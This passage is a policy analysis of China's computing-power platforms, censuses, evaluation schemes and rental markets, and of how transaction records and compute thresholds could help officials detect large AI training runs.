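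Sales of computing power allow a rough check on the coverage figure of 14 percent. Use of public AI computing services had reached 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025, according to Li Wanchenxi (2026) in Securities Daily. If that was the total for one year, it equals about 160,000 cards running around the clock. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, these cards in use on the public market would amount to 160 EFLOPS, about a tenth of the national AI capacity of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year. That share is at least compatible with 14 percent. Including idle cards would raise it, but the assumed speed is generous for many Chinese cards, and a slower speed would lower it.

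The National Data Administration's platform covers much more computing power. In July 2026 it had connected 1,400 of the country's 2,400 EFLOPS, as Wang Yunshan (2026) reported for People's Daily in *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台*. At the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS for outside users, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

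| What the platform does with the capacity | Amount | National AI capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors it (National Data Administration, July 2026) | 1,400 EFLOPS | 2,400 EFLOPS | 58% |
| Aggregates it (service platform, September 2026) | 362 EFLOPS | 2,592 EFLOPS | 14%, if comparable |
| Can schedule it (National Data Administration, end of 2025) | 110 EFLOPS | 1,590 EFLOPS | 7%, if comparable |

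Owners seem much more willing to send monitoring data to a government platform than to let it place jobs on their machines. This is fairly good news for AI oversight, because an official who wants to know about a training run needs the data but doesn't need to rent out the cluster. However, the data may include little more than a daily capacity figure.

Coverage of 14 percent would also leave about 2,230 EFLOPS outside the service platform, enough for more than 200 clusters of 10,000 modern chips, and a developer needs only one such cluster for the run in the example. The covered part is also not a random sample. MIIT's action plan aims at public computing power, and Shanghai recruited suppliers for its platforms through an open call in 2026. Suppliers that joined promised to connect their resources and report their type and scale, but companies with no computing power to sell had little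 reason to respond.

National AI capacity rose by 407 EFLOPS between the end of June and the end of September 2026, more than all the capacity the service platform had aggregated since its launch.

The national total is hard to verify from outside. MIIT's figure for March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS, more than 6,000 times China's capacity on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Some experts speculated about a hidden pool of machines, according to Chen Wei-ting's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report for the Taiwanese site Anue. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra explained the gap differently, saying that China no longer submits its best machines to the list and that performance figures for AI computing are usually higher than those for general computing. Comparing the agencies' own totals also takes some care. In November the National Data Administration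 put all of China's computing power at 3,100 EFLOPS, according to *我国算力总规模已达到310万PFLOPS，位居世界第二* (2026), from the news outlet Jiemian. The service platform's share of that total would be just under 12 percent.

### Counting data centres that have nothing to sell

The Chinese government has other ways to count data centres that never join a market. In a survey for 2024, MIIT registered every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks on the China Computing Power Platform. A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, according to Shanghai's notice on the survey, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts, or roughly what 250 modern AI cards consume. The cluster in the training example would draw about 40 times as much.

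A few months later the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a joint census of computing power. Shanghai's census notice of April 2025 covers general and AI computing facilities in the city, including those that companies were still building or planning. Supercomputers are not among the types it lists. Companies had to describe their facilities as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. The questions covered:

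- investment, construction and operation;
- computing capacity, the number of chips and the share of Chinese-made chips;
- the number of standard racks and the share in use;
- the design ratio of total electricity use to the computers' own use, and the share of green power.

The census's scope is not limited to capacity for rent, so a company that trains models on its own chips should have had to answer too. In one respect, this makes the census more useful to an AI overseer than the service platform, because it can show where the large private clusters are. The census did not collect data on customers or jobs.

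The European Union also has a compulsory register, created for energy policy. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year, directly or through a national scheme. The duty applies to companies' in-house data centres as well as commercial ones, but not to those that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators report energy and water use, waste heat, renewable power, floor area, data traffic, and measures of server and storage capacity. The European Commission publishes only aggregate results.

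Like the Chinese census, the EU register includes sites whether or not they have anything to sell. But it lacks the number and make of AI chips, which the Chinese authorities at least partly record, and annual reporting is far too slow to detect a job in progress. The example training run would use roughly 6 gigawatt-hours on a 10-megawatt site, about 7 percent of what the site could use in a year, and could not be distinguished in the annual total. If the run took place in January, that total would reach the database up to 16 months later.

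### Errors and how officials could catch them

All these counts depend mainly on what companies report about themselves. In the census, Shanghai's authorities made each company primarily responsible for its data and promised a system for tracing bad data and holding someone accountable. They also ruled out most changes after submission, which prevents a company from revising its figures to suit a later purpose but makes honest mistakes harder to fix.

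Sellers tend to exaggerate, whereas a company answering a census might prefer to leave something out, especially Nvidia chips it had acquired despite American export controls. But the notice forbids anyone to leak or sell the data, which should reassure some companies.

The way the platforms are set up leads to double counting. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）*, a CAICT report of January 2026, describes separate networks that have grown up by industry and region, including those of the telecoms operators, local governments and the supercomputing internet. The Shanghai call for suppliers served two platforms. Adding the service platform's 362 EFLOPS to the 1,450 that the National Data Administration monitored a month earlier gives 1,812 EFLOPS, or 70 percent of national AI capacity. If every cluster on the smaller platform were also on the larger one, the correct share would be 56 percent. Both percentages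 assume that the platforms use the same format. Matching the identifiers in the two databases would show how much they overlap, if both agencies recorded them and agreed to share them.

Census data goes out of date faster than platform data. China's AI capacity was about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, three months after the census date, and 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026. At least two-thirds of the later capacity was therefore not yet running when companies filled in the forms, though the questions about planned facilities will have captured some of it. Automated daily or hourly reports stay much more current, but a platform can keep showing the last good reading after a connection breaks, so officials also need to know when each cluster last reported.

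Energy inspections can help check a company's computing capacity without relying on its own chip count. Shanghai's 2026 inspection programme covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (about 2 megawatts) and compares their energy use with official limits. The inspectors are looking for waste, but their readings would also expose a centre that claimed to be running 5,000 modern cards on 1 megawatt, and could reveal one that used 10 megawatts but had registered only a few hundred cards.

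## How third parties evaluate computing-power markets and transactions

MIIT wants an independent check on what companies in the rental market report about themselves. It calls this third-party evaluation, meaning an assessment by a body other than the buyer, the seller or the regulator.

The action plan covers third-party evaluation in one sentence, in a box beside its first three tasks. It calls for an indicator system for the computing-power market, and for support to third parties that assess how credible interconnection, transactions and quality are. The plan doesn't name an evaluator, say who should pay one, or give one the right to enter a data centre or read a contract. It also sets no consequence for a bad result. Elsewhere, the plan asks the regional and industry platforms to offer their own "trusted verification", and tells officials to list providers by type of service and select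 exemplary companies. Third-party ratings would help officials make that selection.

MIIT does not appear to have published the indicator system, and in July 2026 it was still only promising standards for evaluating services, as 聯合新聞網's *陸加快6G、衛星通信等技術攻關 將制定算力市場化定價標準* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, research institutes, associations and companies have built separate schemes, which evaluate three quite different things:

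| What they evaluate | What goes in | Who measures | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market | Capacity, use, energy, prices | CAICT, universities, price-data firms | Index or ranking | Governments, investors, traders |
| A provider or platform | Documents, demonstrations, logs | Institutes under MIIT, certification bodies | Pass, rating or title | Buyers, officials, the provider's own sales staff |
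| A single transaction | Contract, metered use, invoice, payment | Billing inspectors, subsidy offices | Confirmed or disputed bill | Customers, regulators, subsidy offices |

### Indices of capacity and use

CAICT's computing-power development index compares provinces by the scale of their capacity and by the industry, technology, environment and applications around it. Its wider research treats capacity as a source of economic growth. In *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), CAICT estimated from data on 336 cities between 2017 and 2022 that 1 percent more computing capacity goes with 0.043 percent more GDP. The model controls for population, investment, trade and other factors, but the estimate probably still overstates how much a new data centre adds to a city's GDP, because growing cities also attract data centres.

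Researchers at Tsinghua University and a centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, built an index of the "East Data, West Computing" hubs for *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (2024). The index covers efficient equipment, energy saving and clean power. One of the data-centre clusters is in Horinger, so the centre there has a local interest in the result.

MIIT launched the policy to make better use of idle machines, so utilisation ought to be central to any official index. Existing schemes define it in incompatible ways. One rating scheme counts the racks that are switched on, Xiamen's platform counts the capacity on lease, and engineers measure how fast jobs run relative to the hardware's peak. At a hypothetical site, 80 percent of the racks are on, customers lease 60 percent of the cards in those racks, and their jobs run at 40 percent of peak. The owner could truthfully publish any of these percentages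 as the site's utilisation, although the site performs only about 19 percent of the operations its hardware allows (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4). CAICT's 2025 report credits a Shenzhen scheduling company with 78 percent "resource utilisation" without specifying which measure it used.

Measurement of computing power may improve. In 2026 China's market regulator and its economic planning commission issued a guide to AI metrology, the science of measurement applied to AI. According to the state broadcaster, it will cover the efficiency of computing power. A common test of speed would make ratings of different sites comparable and help AI overseers determine how much computing a given cluster can actually do.

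### What rental prices reveal

Outside China, private companies have gone furthest in evaluating the price of computing power. Buyers and sellers usually negotiate rents privately, so two customers may pay very different amounts for the same chips. Data firms collect these prices and publish a daily average for each chip model. Exchanges want to use the averages to settle futures, which are contracts that pay out according to a later price. A developer planning a training run could buy futures now, and if rents rose before the run began, the profit would cover part of the higher bill.

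Rents for AI chips have been volatile. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May 2026 that the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Rent for the older H100 had risen 63 percent in a month, according to the data firm Ornn, which has a deal with the owner of the New York Stock Exchange.

The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced that month that it would base futures on the indices of another data firm, Silicon Data. These indices track the price of renting chips on demand, without a long commitment. In August CME Group set the launch for 5 October, subject to regulatory review, with one contract for the H100 and one for the Blackwell B200. That date passed without approval. Basar (2026) reports in *CME on Track for Record Year* that on 23 October CME Group's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval "sooner rather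 than later".

Futures based on a smaller competitor's indices began trading first. Compute Desk (2026) announced on 3 December that they were trading on a venue in Cyprus, and the company describes this as the first such market under EU regulation. Professional traders can take positions on four Nvidia chip models and settle in cash, so no computing power changes hands. The company says it builds its indices from verified private deals for large blocks of reserved capacity. Those deals are more relevant to AI oversight than on-demand rentals, because a developer that needs 10,000 linked chips for a month will normally have to reserve them.

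A rising price shows that demand is growing faster than supply. An overseer might look for new training runs when reserved H100 rental prices jump, but Semafor reported that memory shortages were pushing prices up. An average price also doesn't distinguish one customer renting 10,000 cards from 1,000 customers renting ten each, and a developer with its own chips may not affect the index at all.

The futures don't show who is using the chips either. Each CME contract represents a month's rent for one chip, so a developer hedging the 6.25 million card-hours in the earlier training example would need more than 8,500 contracts. The broker would know who held that position, but the holder could also be a bank that had lent to a data centre, or a speculator who had never rented a chip.

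The records behind an index could be much more informative than the index itself. To verify a private deal, Compute Desk presumably sees a contract or an invoice, which normally names the customer. The company publishes only the average, which is all its clients need, and sellers would probably stop sharing their contracts if it published more.

### Ratings of providers and platforms

CAICT has rated scheduling services since at least 2023. Its best-documented evaluations belong to a family of "trusted" schemes that grew out of its work on cloud services. Tianyi Cloud (2023), China Telecom's cloud company, described two of them when it announced that it had passed both:

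- The evaluation of trusted scheduling services covers companies already connected to an interconnection platform. CAICT examines their service rules, technical capability and operations. The service should let a customer submit a job through a portal and get the result back, whichever provider, chip type or region the job ends up in.
- The evaluation of single scheduling platforms covers companies that schedule their own machines. Tianyi Cloud passed the version for owned resources.

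Both address a problem for buyers, who can't easily test whether a scheduler works across several providers before they sign up. As Tianyi Cloud describes them, neither involves asking what the customer's job is for. The company listed its passes alongside awards for its scheduling platform, which suggests their main use so far is marketing.

Shenzhen's draft standard for rating computing-power platforms, *算力服务平台能力评估* (2026), gives much more detail. The city's Internet of Things association put it out for comment, and an evaluator, a buyer or the platform itself could apply it. It has four groups of indicators:

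| Group | Main indicators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic resources | Own and schedulable capacity in FP16, storage, bandwidth between cards and servers | Delivery lists, purchase records, scheduling agreements, screenshots, specifications or demonstrations |
| Service | Seconds needed to add or release capacity, share of time available, speed of technical support | Demonstrations, monitoring records, service agreements |
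| Security | Intrusion detection, logs, backups, share of capacity from certified Chinese chips | Certificates, six months of logs, demonstrations |
| Computing and electricity | Site's total energy use relative to the computers' own, computation per watt | Energy measurements |

The draft sets no weights, points or pass mark, so two evaluators could agree on every indicator and still give a platform different totals. For example, a hypothetical platform might score 90 for resources, 60 for security and 75 for each of the other two groups. Its total would be 78 if resources counted for 40 percent and the other groups for 20 percent each, but 72 if security counted for 40 percent instead.

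The evidence for capacity is also weak. A platform proves how many chips it owns with delivery lists and payment records, which show that it bought them but not that they still work. To count other companies' chips, it needs only an agreement or a letter of authorisation, so several platforms could claim the same cluster.

Chengfang Technology, which values chips for lenders, has built a business on this weakness. It points out that an invoice proves only what a machine cost, and says its system tracks whether each chip is online and how it performs. Both claims come from a promotional article on China.com (2026), and there is no independent test of the system, but the criticism of invoices is sound. Banks have good reason to pay for such checks, since a chip that doesn't run is poor collateral.

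The most interesting requirement in the Shenzhen draft for AI oversight is that platforms must keep logs of data processing, model training and inference (running a finished model) for at least six months and provide them for the evaluation. An evaluator could use those logs to tell training from inference, which is not possible from the fields in the national identifier. However, when a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the platform may have no record of the job beyond the load on the machines. The draft includes the logs as a security measure, so an evaluator could mark the requirement as met after confirming only that they exist.

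### One score worked through

The China Academy of Industrial Internet, another institute under MIIT, has a scheme with complete scoring rules. It awards data centres the title of "industrial intelligent computing base" if they serve manufacturers and other industrial companies well. In its evaluation standard, the academy (2024) gives each applicant three scores out of 100 and weights them as follows:

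Total = 50% × industrial value + 30% × technical capability + 20% × data access

An applicant needs at least 60 on each criterion and a total above 80. The thresholds depend on whether it wants to be a base for a city, a province, a larger region or an industry. For data access, an applicant gets 100 if it shows or promises that it will send the academy the required data every day, and zero otherwise.

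Suppose the Gansu company applies to be a city base. The details of its application are invented, except for the 1,000 cards and their combined peak of one EFLOPS.

- Industrial value: it has 12 industrial customers, who use 25 percent of its computing power. The minimums are 10 customers and 20 percent. It spends too little on research and has no government research project, which costs it 10 points each. Score: 80.
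- Technical capability: its capacity is twice the required minimum. It loses 5 points because it has only 400 standard racks where the academy wants 500, and 20 because half its cards are from Nvidia. Score: 75.
- Data access: it agrees to report daily. Score: 100.

The total is 40 + 22.5 + 20, or 82.5, and the company gets its title.

Suppose one customer takes the other 75 percent of the cards to train a general-purpose AI model. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 cards would finish the training run from the earlier example in 347 days. The company's score would stay at 82.5 because it still meets the threshold for industrial use. But if three of its small industrial customers left, it would fall below the compulsory minimum of ten, so its industrial value would drop to zero and it would fail the evaluation. The academy reviews each base every year for the first three years, so it would probably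 notice the loss of industrial customers, but nothing in the scoring would draw its attention to the AI developer.

The weighting does secure a steady flow of data, because an applicant with perfect scores on everything except data access would reach exactly 80, just short of the required total, and would also fail the 60-point minimum. The daily report includes the site's total and idle capacity by type of chip, which can rule out a large run but can't identify one. If the Gansu company reported no idle capacity, officials could work out that its cluster performed at most 8.6 × 10^22 operations that day. At that rate the example run would take at least 104 days, so a cluster that had been busy for a month could not have completed it alone.

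### Did the buyer get the promised capacity?

To check a single transaction, an evaluator compares what the seller promised and billed with what the machines delivered. A lease of 1,000 cards for 30 days should supply 720,000 card-hours. If 30 cards were broken for ten days, the customer received 7,200 fewer card-hours, 1 percent less than it paid for. The evaluator also needs to test the cards' speed, since slow cards can supply every card-hour and still provide less computing power than the seller promised.

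No Chinese scheme appears to offer this as a routine third-party service. MIIT's billing notice comes closest, but it leaves companies to inspect their own systems, with help from a specialised office for testing telecoms billing. IT之家 reports that the ministry singled out the cases most likely to cause disputes, such as AI agents that incur several kinds of charge at once and long conversations billed by the token. The August 2026 trials included checks on the number of tokens sold.

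Subsidy offices have a stronger incentive to examine individual deals because they pay part of the bill. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area sets aside 100 million yuan a year for "computing vouchers", which refund up to 30 percent of an organisation's spending on renting AI chips for model training and applications. According to the district's application guide (2026), applicants must submit the lease, tax invoice, settlement statement and proof of payment. They must also have rented from an unrelated company, which makes it harder to claim for a sham deal.

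These files contain much of what an AI overseer would want. They name the customer and seller, restrict the purpose to AI, and give the amount paid. At the 2025 rent of 13 yuan per card-hour, the example training run would cost about 81 million yuan. A 30 percent refund would exceed the district's annual limit of 20 million yuan per company, so the claim would stand out. But the refund covers computing power the applicant has already used, so officials would normally learn about the run too late to stop it. A developer that preferred secrecy could also choose not to claim the refund.

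### What AI overseers would still lack

The existing schemes give an overseer only part of what it needs to know about the customer, the job and the resulting model:

| Scheme | Customer | Kind of job | Accumulated operations | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-base rating | List of industrial customers | Field of each listed customer | Upper limit from daily capacity | None |
| Shenzhen draft | Not an indicator | Training and inference logs | None | None |
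| Beijing vouchers | Applicant's name | AI training or applications | Estimate from the bill, if the chip type is known | None |
| Rental price indices | None published | None | None | None |

Adding the customer's name would take little work, at least for direct leases, because Xiamen's interface already includes it. An evaluator could check a sample of the names against signed contracts.

Recording the kind of job would require little more than another field. Shanghai's authorities already require companies that want to rent through the city's platforms to have a definite need for computing power and a plan for research or applications. They could also ask whether the company intends to train a general-purpose model. An evaluator could check the answer against the load on the machines, since a long training run keeps many cards busy at once.

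Platforms could also estimate the number of operations from the kinds of data that Xiamen collects. The city's hourly utilisation rates may measure how busy a chip was rather than how close it came to its peak speed, which would make the estimate too high. An overestimate is tolerable for a first screening because it leads officials to review too many jobs rather than too few.

To assess the risk a model poses, an evaluator would have to test the finished model or study its training data and intended use. That takes specialists and access to a developer's most valuable secrets, so it can't be done by adding another measure to a computing-power rating. A rating could at best flag the customers whose models warrant such an assessment.

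### Who chooses, pays and checks the evaluators

Even a well-designed indicator is of little use if the evaluator has reasons to be lenient. In the industrial-base scheme, an applicant signs an "evaluation and consulting service agreement" with the academy before the academy reviews its documents and visits the site. The rules don't state a fee, but the agreement makes the applicant the academy's client. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and China Telecom, which all sell computing power, helped draft the standard. The academy can withdraw the title of a base that fails its review and doesn't improve, but it can't fine the base.

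In Shenzhen, the China Quality Certification Centre helped write the draft standard, which accepts the centre's own certificates as evidence of security. Platform operators, customers and evaluators all took part in the drafting, according to the drafting notes (深圳市物联网产业协会, 2026). Under the draft, evaluators are to be independent and platforms are to provide truthful data, but it does not specify who selects, accredits or pays the evaluator. Evaluators can spot-check storage on site or by video, but they rely on paperwork to assess a platform's computing capacity.

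CAICT belongs to the ministry that runs the policy, and it builds one of the national platforms. It also led the design of the network's architecture, working with telecoms operators and cloud companies, the kinds of company it evaluates. These roles give CAICT expertise that few others have, but they would also make it awkward for CAICT to report that interconnection was working badly.

Participation in writing standards is normal, since the people who know the technology mostly work for the companies that sell it. Payment and selection matter more, and a large field experiment has tested them. In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party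 Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try out an alternative over two years. They took 473 factories and picked 233 at random for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

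Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 percent. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers made the changes together, the trial can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

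Much of this would carry over to computing power. The Chinese ratings use many thresholds, such as 65 percent of racks in use or 70 percent of capacity from Chinese chips, and an evaluator who depends on the applicant's fee has the same temptation to report a figure just above the threshold. If the institutes published all the scores, anyone could check for a suspicious cluster of results just above the thresholds. A node could collect the fees from sellers and choose the evaluator at random. Repeat checks should also be easier than in a factory, because a second evaluator can run the same test calculation on a sample of cards within minutes.

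Other conditions are less favourable. The factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish or even close them, whereas a data centre with a poor rating mainly loses a selling point. Assigning evaluators by lot requires a pool of competent ones, but a few institutes close to MIIT do much of the evaluation. A second evaluator can easily confirm that 1,000 cards exist, but to find out what they were computing last month, it needs logs that were kept at the time and that the seller couldn't alter.

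Random checks also work best against habitual cheating. If one report in five gets a repeat check, an evaluator who falsified ten reports would have an 89 percent chance of being caught, while one who falsified a single report would have a 20 percent chance. That is good enough for a ministry that wants honest market statistics, since one false report among hundreds barely changes the total. An AI overseer would do better to check every cluster big enough to host a large training run, because a single false report might conceal one.

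## What transaction records can show about training and running AI models

An overseer who wants to check every cluster that could host a large training run first has to decide what counts as large. Researchers use the term "compute threshold" for an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and two thresholds are the most discussed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until the government revoked the order in January 2025. Since nobody sells computing power by the FLOP, officials would have to estimate FLOP from card-hours.

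### From card-hours to operations

The conversion takes one line:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An invoice in card-hours already combines the number of chips with the time. For Nvidia's H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards in openly released models, gives a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. At 40 percent utilisation, one card-hour is therefore 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The two thresholds become:

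- 10^25 FLOP: 7 million card-hours, or about 3,250 H100s for 90 days
- 10^26 FLOP: 70 million card-hours, or about 32,500 H100s for 90 days

Published estimates can differ considerably from these. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, Lennart Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 at that utilisation, so they may have assumed a slower version of the chip or left a margin.

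DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published enough about one of its models to test the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main training stage used 2.664 million card-hours. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, that would give an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 15 percent too high.

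That calculation uses the H100's peak speed, although DeepSeek trained on the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the H800 as having the same architecture but slower links between chips and lower FP64 speed, which hardly matters for this kind of training. DeepSeek's actual utilisation works out at 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which an invoice would not record. These chips process that format about twice as fast, so DeepSeek used less than 35 percent of what the hardware could do.

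The same test works on other models whose developers published both card-hours and training compute:

| Model or study | Card-hours | Training compute | Estimate at 40% utilisation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, main stage | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | +15% |
| Apertus 70B | About 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | +27% |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | +97% |
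| Deep Ignorance | 15,600 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^22 | −29% |

Utilisation can fall well below the assumed 40 percent. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured average of 21 percent on older A100 chips. Newer chips don't necessarily do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent on Nvidia's B300, or 18 percent after counting the slow periods when a run restarts. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), however, cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. So 40 percent is reasonable for a well-run cluster of H100s but too high for many other clusters.

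Errors of this size matter near a threshold. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model trained at a Swiss supercomputing centre, estimates that a realistic training schedule, including overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 cards. An official who assumed 40 percent utilisation would convert those 8.8 million card-hours to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the true figure is a third below it.

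For a first screening, an overseer could assume a high utilisation. At 60 percent, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 4.7 million H100 card-hours, and at 20 percent it takes 14 million. Reviewing every customer above 4.7 million card-hours would catch nearly all runs of at least 10^25 FLOP, along with some well below that threshold. The review could then use measured utilisation in place of the assumed figure.

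### The same run on Chinese chips

The type of chip can matter even more than utilisation. Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that it had trained a large model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. Ascend chips vary in speed by generation. For example, a card with a peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one of the sample values in Xiamen's interface specification, would perform 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour at 30 percent utilisation, less than a quarter of the figure for the H100.

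On such cards, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 31 million card-hours, or about seven months on a cluster of 6,000. An invoice for 10 million card-hours could therefore represent 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, which is above the threshold, or 3.2 × 10^24 on these cards, which is below it. A record of card-hours without the chip model is close to useless for this purpose. The national identifier does include the model and rated speed, so officials could convert card-hours to FLOP if they linked each invoice to the identifier of the cluster that did the work.

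### Why national totals hide a large run

A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days performs 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, it needs chips with a combined peak of about 32 EFLOPS, or 1.2 percent of the AI capacity that China reported for September 2026. China had added almost 13 times that much capacity over the preceding three months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 0.12 percent.

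Regional usage totals help a little in detecting large runs. Inner Mongolia had 297 EFLOPS of AI capacity in May 2026, according to Global Times, so the larger run would use 11 percent of it. Officials might notice the increase, but a few hundred ordinary customers arriving at once would look the same in the totals.

To find a training run split among several sellers, officials would need to add up each customer's records across sellers. Suppose a developer rents 2.5 million H100 card-hours from each of four companies because none of them has more to spare. Each seller would calculate 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and see nothing remarkable, but the four leases would total 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. China's unified social credit code would let officials match the four customer records if all four sellers reported them.

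Resellers obscure who is using the computing power. A reseller that buys 10 million card-hours for 500 small firms looks like a major AI developer in the original seller's records, while a developer that rents through several resellers doesn't appear in them. To correct both errors, resellers would have to report their own customers in the same format, which the published workflow for the nodes does not require.

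Adding up a customer's leases gives an upper limit on the computation used in any single training run. The four leases might have served four unrelated projects, and whether they could have served a single project depends on the links between the clusters. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation. A customer with 3,250 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a provider could flag the lease when the customer signs it.

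Transaction records don't cover computing power that nobody rents. DeepSeek trained V3 on what it calls its own cluster, and the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rent of $2 per card-hour. If the company owned the chips, the run would have left no lease or rental invoice. The national service platform also covers only about 14 percent of AI capacity, on the most direct reading, which further limits what a search can find.

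### The case for thresholds and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for using training compute as a first filter. Training compute correlates with what a model can do. A developer can calculate it easily, even before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine the precautions.

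Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler respond that she pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds. If a threshold only selects models for examination, a harmless model above it leads to an unnecessary review and little else. The serious failures are dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and several developments since 2024 have made these more likely.

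A growing number of AI models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord warned that this extra computation at run time could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24, because the model makes many attempts at each task. But Ord adds that a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times its usual computation per question, might be unable to make good use of most of it.

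Reinforcement learning has become more important too. In this stage, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Heim and Koessler recommended not counting compute used after the main training stage, because later stages typically added about 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. This suited DeepSeek-V3, whose final stage took 5,000 of its 2.788 million card-hours, but it suits reasoning models less well because their developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

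Better methods also reduce the compute a given capability requires. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model DeepSeek released in September 2026 performs on a par with the larger V4-Pro in the company's own tests. The newer model uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Training it on the same amount of text would take between a sixth and a third as many operations as training V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes the newer model's performance partly to better training data, which records of computing power could not reveal.

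These changes are a reason to lower thresholds, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators could struggle to examine that many. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker then led research, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for measuring FLOP.

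Proposals for international agreements differ even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. The thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and those for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. On H100s, 10^22 FLOP is about 7,000 card-hours, an ordinary purchase for a university laboratory. Rental records are reasonably well suited to identifying the few customers who use close to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold of 10^22 would flag a huge number of customers.

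### What belongs in the count

Even an exact threshold leaves open which operations count toward it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the main training stage, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main stage, partly because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count everything they spend on a project before the system is finished. Its main concern is distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3 learned reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series, but its published card-hours exclude the training of that model, as well as DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. A narrow definition of what to count could let a developer report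 a small number for a model that depended on a very large effort.

Casper and colleagues propose exempting both resources that anyone can obtain for free and work done solely to reduce risks to society. They would allow reasonable estimates, but require an itemised report that explains each one. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because model-written data takes a lot of computing power to produce but costs less than human-written data, which takes almost none.

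Rental records come closer to this broad count than to the narrow one, because providers bill for failed runs, experiments and idle days as well as the final run. Their bills are therefore a poor measure of the final run, but a good check on the developer's itemised report. If a developer reports 9 million card-hours and its providers billed it for 12 million, an auditor can ask about the other 3 million. The difference may have a harmless explanation, such as broken cards or a second model.

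### What a provider can infer

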